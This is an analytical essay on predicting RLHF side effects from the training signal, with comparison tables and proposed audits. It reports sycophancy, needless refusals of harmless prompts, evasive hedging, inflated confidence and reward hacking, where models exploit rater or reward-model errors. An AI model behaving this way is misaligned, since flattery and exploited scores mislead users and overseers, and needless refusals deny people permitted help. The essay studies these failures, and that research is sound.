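Tracing what the training signal rewards correctly predicts that this kind of failure will occur and in which direction. Within one experimental setup, it can also predict the size accurately. But the size estimate came from fitting a curve to gold scores, and developers have no gold model for ordinary conversation, so they can expect quality to fall eventually without knowing when.

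Gold scores also can't detect lost variety, because the gold model scores one answer at a time. Gao and colleagues note that a model can change in ways that increase its KL divergence without raising either the proxy score or the gold score. A model that stops giving one of two equally good answers changes in this way.

### Predictions compared with findings

The table shows what could have been predicted about each side effect of RLHF from what the training signal rewards, with sycophancy included for comparison. These predictions were made in hindsight and rely partly on evaluator biases that researchers measured only after the models had shown the faults.

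| Side effect | Prediction from the evaluator's errors | Finding | Existence right? | Direction right? | Size right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | More agreement where agreeing scores higher | Best-of-N selection shifted replies that way | Yes | Yes | Partly, since it also depends on the starting model |
| Lost variety | Drift toward text that raters overrate | Narrowing also occurred under equal and random rewards, and in SFT | Partly | Partly | No |
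| Extreme token probabilities | None if the scoring is correct | Average confidence rose from 0.88 to above 0.98 with a correct checker | No | No | No |
| Inflated stated confidence | Higher figures, because reward models favour them | A corrected reward model lowered calibration error on all six test sets | Yes | Yes | No |
| Evasive non-answers | More evasion if raters reward it | Anthropic reported both the ratings and the evasion | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
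| Needless refusals | More refusals if safety scores carry over to harmless prompts | SFT examples alone could cause them | Partly | Yes | No |
| Qualified wording | Less of it, because evaluators mark down doubt | Fewer phrases like "I think", but the warnings remain unexplained | Partly | Partly | Unknown |

Side effects are easiest to trace to the training signal when a rater or reward model can detect the fault in a single reply, as with flattery, a confidence score or an evasion. Tracing is hardest when the fault shows up only across many replies, such as when a model has stopped giving an alternative, or is right only 70% of the time when its token probabilities are 99%.

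Raters' preference for familiar text helps predict which answers remain when a model's output becomes less varied, but it doesn't explain why text-davinci-002 preferred 97 as a random number.

A correct prediction can also lead a developer to the wrong fix. Tracing needless refusals back to the training signal suggests checking the safety ratings, but Kim and Kim made such refusals much rarer by rewording the SFT examples. A developer who predicted the refusals from biased ratings would have been right to expect them, but might have spent months on the ratings without addressing the cause in the SFT examples.

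### When there is nothing to trace

One response to this record is that side effects can't be predicted from what the training signal rewards. The best evidence for this comes from coin-flip rewards, which carry no information about the answers. In the experiments by Park and colleagues, entropy fell when both clipping limits were in place and rose when the researchers removed the upper limit. The rewards were random in both cases, so even someone who knew everything about the evaluator couldn't have used that knowledge to predict which way entropy would change.

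The results with coin-flip rewards refute the claim that every side effect of RLHF starts with a mistaken score. Narrowing during SFT also refutes it, because the model has no scores to exploit there. But both results are compatible with the weaker claim that an evaluator's mistakes tend to show up in the model. The coin-flip results don't weaken the evidence on sycophancy or copied summaries.

On current evidence, tracing is incomplete, but we don't know how much it misses in ordinary RLHF. A real reward model favours some answers over others, and the effect of this preference could be much stronger than the small bias from clipping. Nobody has measured the two effects separately in a full chat model.

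### Counting the whole objective as the signal

A defender of the Goodhart explanation could reply that the "signal" should include everything the training objective rewards. A user who asks for jokes wants good jokes and some variety, but the objective rewards only the jokes' average quality. On this view, the average score is a poor measure of what the user wants even if every individual score is correct, so Goodhart's law applies again.

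There is some mathematical support for treating the objective this way. Korbak and colleagues show that the KL penalty can be written as part of the reward, which then becomes

r(y) + β · [log π_ref(y) − log π(y)]

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model gives an answer 20% of the time. If the trained model gives it 80% of the time, the answer loses about 0.14 points, even though no rater has changed their mind about it. The deduction depends on how often the model gives the answer, which raters normally can't see.

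Read this way, tracing predicts both the repeated joke and the extreme token probabilities, and anyone could have worked out these predictions before training a model. But they follow from the form of the objective, so they would be the same for careless raters, careful raters and a perfect automatic check. Defending tracing this way preserves a general rule about optimization, but it means giving up the claim that we should look to evaluators to predict side effects.

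The broader definition still doesn't cover every side effect. With coin-flip rewards and no KL penalty, every model has the same expected reward, so the objective can't explain why clipping narrows a model's outputs. Olmo 3's Think lineage lost most of its variety of meaning in SFT, before preference training began. If we also counted the update rule and the SFT examples as part of the signal, tracing a fault to the signal would only show that it came from training.

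This defence still offers a useful habit, checking every term in the objective for unintended rewards. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) studies training that rewards entropy instead of penalising distance from a reference model. Total entropy grows with the number of tokens, so if each token contributes 1 nat, a 300-token reply earns three times the bonus of a 100-token reply. A model could therefore earn a larger bonus by rambling, and the researchers adjust for length to prevent this. Tracing works here because the objective now rewards a measure of variety that a model can exploit.

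### Does whatever goes unmeasured decay?

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that post-training damages calibration because training optimizes what developers measure, and they generally don't measure calibration. This explanation doesn't require any evaluator to make a mistake. But "measure" could mean either that developers report calibration after training or that the objective rewards it during training.

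Reporting would help because a developer who saw calibration getting worse could choose an earlier version of the model or change the reward. A lack of reporting explains why a fault stays in the released model, but not how it got there.

Neglect alone also doesn't explain why a property would change in the same direction across models. Developers don't measure how many of a model's sentences begin with a vowel, but we wouldn't expect that number to fall in one model after another. For token probabilities, the direction comes from the reward, which is highest when the model always gives the most likely answer.

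One of Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's own examples also involves a bad incentive rather than neglect. They cite an observation that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so these benchmarks favour guessing.

A better argument for decay is that pretraining leaves many models close to perfect calibration, so a random change will usually make calibration worse. Neglect could therefore explain why calibration error tends to rise. But it can't explain why instruction-tuned models are mostly overconfident, because random changes would make some models overconfident and others underconfident.

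The argument doesn't work for variety, because a pretrained model isn't at its maximum entropy; a model with random weights spreads its probability much more evenly. Random changes to a pretrained model can therefore increase its entropy, as they did when Chen and colleagues used coin-flip rewards and switched clipping off.

The experiment by Ma and colleagues is a fair test because their ordinary GRPO run rewarded only correct answers and ignored the model's stated confidence. Two measures of that confidence then changed in opposite directions. Stated confidence became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, but its calibration error fell because the model got more answers right.

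Even when training rewards entropy directly, entropy can rise or fall depending on the data. *Magistral* (2025), a report on Mistral AI's reasoning model of that name, describes adding an entropy bonus when training a model with 3 billion parameters. Entropy fell despite the bonus when the training data was only maths problems, but rose far too much when the data mixed maths and code. Raising the upper clipping limit worked better in both cases. Knowing that a training signal has no entropy term is therefore unlikely to be enough to predict whether entropy will rise or fall.

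### Who predicted what, and when?

Long before ChatGPT, researchers knew that reinforcement learning could narrow the range of a model's outputs. *Magistral* describes the entropy bonus, which is meant to counter this narrowing, as a common strategy and cites the 2017 paper that introduced PPO.

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to music and molecules. They first trained a network on existing melodies, then used reinforcement learning to teach it some rules of music theory. In one version, the reward combined these rules with the original network's probabilities but had no entropy term. The policy that maximizes this reward always chooses the same next note in the same situation. A KL penalty adds an entropy term, so the best policy keeps some variety.

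By 2016, Jaques and colleagues were also worried that hand-written rewards are incomplete or wrong, but they treated this as a separate problem.

Later work repeated the warning in several forms:

| Date | Source | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Jaques and colleagues | Without an entropy term, the best policy is deterministic | Mathematics |
| 2019 | Choshen and colleagues | Likely tokens tend to gain probability, whatever the reward | Simulations and translation experiments |
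| September 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | The KL penalty also acts as an entropy bonus | Reason given for the method |
| September 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | The penalty deters collapse to a single mode | Reason given for the method |
| May 2022 | Korbak and colleagues | Maximising reward alone collapses the distribution | Mathematics and earlier reports |
| October 2022 | Gao and colleagues | Too much optimization lowers true quality | Experiments, including an advance prediction |
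| November 2022 | janus | Text-davinci-002 gives near-certain answers to open questions | Observation, with a mistaken cause |
| July 2023 | Casper and colleagues | Reinforcement learning contributes to mode collapse | Survey of reported results |

The first five entries came before the public argument about mode collapse in chat models. Most relied partly on existing evidence, since Choshen and colleagues had measured the effect in translation, and Korbak and colleagues could cite reports from summarisation, dialogue and code. Read as predictions about later chat models, all five were right that the effects would occur and about their direction. They came from studying the objective or the update rule, and none depended on a rater making a mistake.

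These predictions were much less specific than those of Gao and colleagues. None covered how much variety a chat model would lose, or whether it would lose more in SFT or in reinforcement learning. The proposed remedy, a KL penalty, was also less reliable than it sounded. Kirk and colleagues found that a larger penalty reduced variety among repeated summaries of the same post. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty affected the gold score in the same way as stopping training early.

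It's harder to find a clear advance prediction for calibration. Korbak and colleagues mention that a model's full distribution can provide well-calibrated estimates of its uncertainty, which suggests that collapse would destroy them. But they must have added this remark after the original May 2022 version, because it cites a July paper in which Kadavath and colleagues had already measured an RLHF model's miscalibration. The mathematics of scoring rules was already old, so someone could have made the prediction earlier.

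Anthropic proposed the main explanation for hedging, that raters preferred evasive replies, after it had seen its assistant evade questions. The explanation may still be right, but explaining a known result is easier than predicting it. For example, janus gave a plausible account of how RLHF had narrowed text-davinci-002, but OpenAI hadn't trained that model with RLHF.

People who worried about models exploiting raters often also knew that RLHF could narrow a model's outputs. Christiano co-wrote the 2019 and 2020 OpenAI papers, which give two separate reasons for the KL penalty: it keeps up entropy, and it keeps the model close to text that the reward model can judge. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) repeats both reasons. But the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces the penalty as a way to keep a model from exploiting errors in the reward model.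 A student who learned only this explanation would have little reason to expect narrowing under a perfect reward.

### Looking beyond the evaluator

Casper and colleagues' classification is another way to search for problems. It groups them by whether they come from human feedback, the reward model, the policy, or training the reward model and policy together. Evasive replies favoured by raters belong under human feedback, reward hacking under the reward model, and mode collapse and GPT-4's loss of calibration under the policy.

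Someone working through this list would at least consider mode collapse before finding a mistake in the ratings. It also includes models that behave badly in new situations even though every reward in training was correct. For example, a model may learn a goal that happened to match the right one during training.

Casper and colleagues also classify each problem as tractable or fundamental. Developers can't fully solve a fundamental problem while still using RLHF. The paper considers mode collapse tractable, since developers could use forms of reinforcement learning that match a target distribution, but considers people's inability to judge very difficult tasks fundamental. Mode collapse may therefore be among the easier faults to fix, even though it is one of those that tracing predicts least well.

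The classification groups the objective and the update rule under the policy, although they need different fixes. It also has no separate category for SFT examples, which can reduce variety and cause needless refusals. Some faults fit several categories. For example, overconfident wording can come from raters misled by a confident tone, or from a pretrained model in which confidence and correctness tend to go together.

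Combining their categories with the causes of narrowing gives five kinds of audit:

| Audit | What to do | What it would catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Score pairs of replies that differ in one feature | Flattery, padding, and a bias toward confident or evasive wording | Narrowing under equal or random rewards |
| Objective | Calculate the best model from the reference model, the rewards and β | Repeated jokes, exaggerated majority tastes, extreme token probabilities | Effects of clipping and SFT |
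| Update rule | Shuffle the rewards and track entropy | Narrowing from clipping | Stories with varied wording and the same plot |
| Data mixture | Change the SFT examples and keep the method fixed | Refusals tied to particular words, variety lost by copying a few teachers | Faults that begin in reinforcement learning |
| Outputs | Sample many replies before and after each stage, and test calibration | Any side effect the tests cover | Its cause |

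An evaluator audit should include the question put to raters as well as their answers, because a comparison records which reply a rater preferred but not by how much. In an example from Casper and colleagues, reply A is always worth 1 point to a rater. Reply B is worth 10 points in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% the rater overlooks its value and counts it as zero. Raters then prefer A 60% of the time, although B is worth at least 4 points on average.

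Tracking entropy can reveal a problem early in a run. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a model without a KL penalty to turn questions into database queries. Entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy then levelled off. A small penalty early in training slowed the fall, and accuracy kept improving for longer.

Accuracy alone may not reveal a side effect. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, cites a case where accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of testing while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5. The report is second-hand, so it's better as an illustration than as evidence of how often this happens. Bajaj also describes a bug in a widely used implementation of GRPO that miscalculated updates while the training curves looked normal. A contributor found it by comparing the code with a published specification. None of the five audits is sure to find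 such a bug, so someone also has to check that the code implements the intended method.

These audits affect each other. As Casper and colleagues explain, overrated features become more common in the replies that raters see, while underrated ones disappear. Once the model has stopped producing alternatives, new ratings may not correct the mistake. For example, if a model ends every story with a wedding, asking raters to choose between two of its stories can't reveal that they would have preferred a different ending. A developer who plans another round of ratings should therefore check variety first, and add replies from an earlier version of the model if there is too little.

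Casper and colleagues' disclosure list is less balanced than their classification, with five items under human feedback, two under the reward model and one under the policy. The policy item covers results from evaluations, including attempts to provoke bad behaviour and tests for risky capabilities. The list omits β, clipping limits, SFT examples, output diversity and calibration. A company could therefore complete it honestly without giving outsiders enough information to tell why its model gives everyone the same answer.
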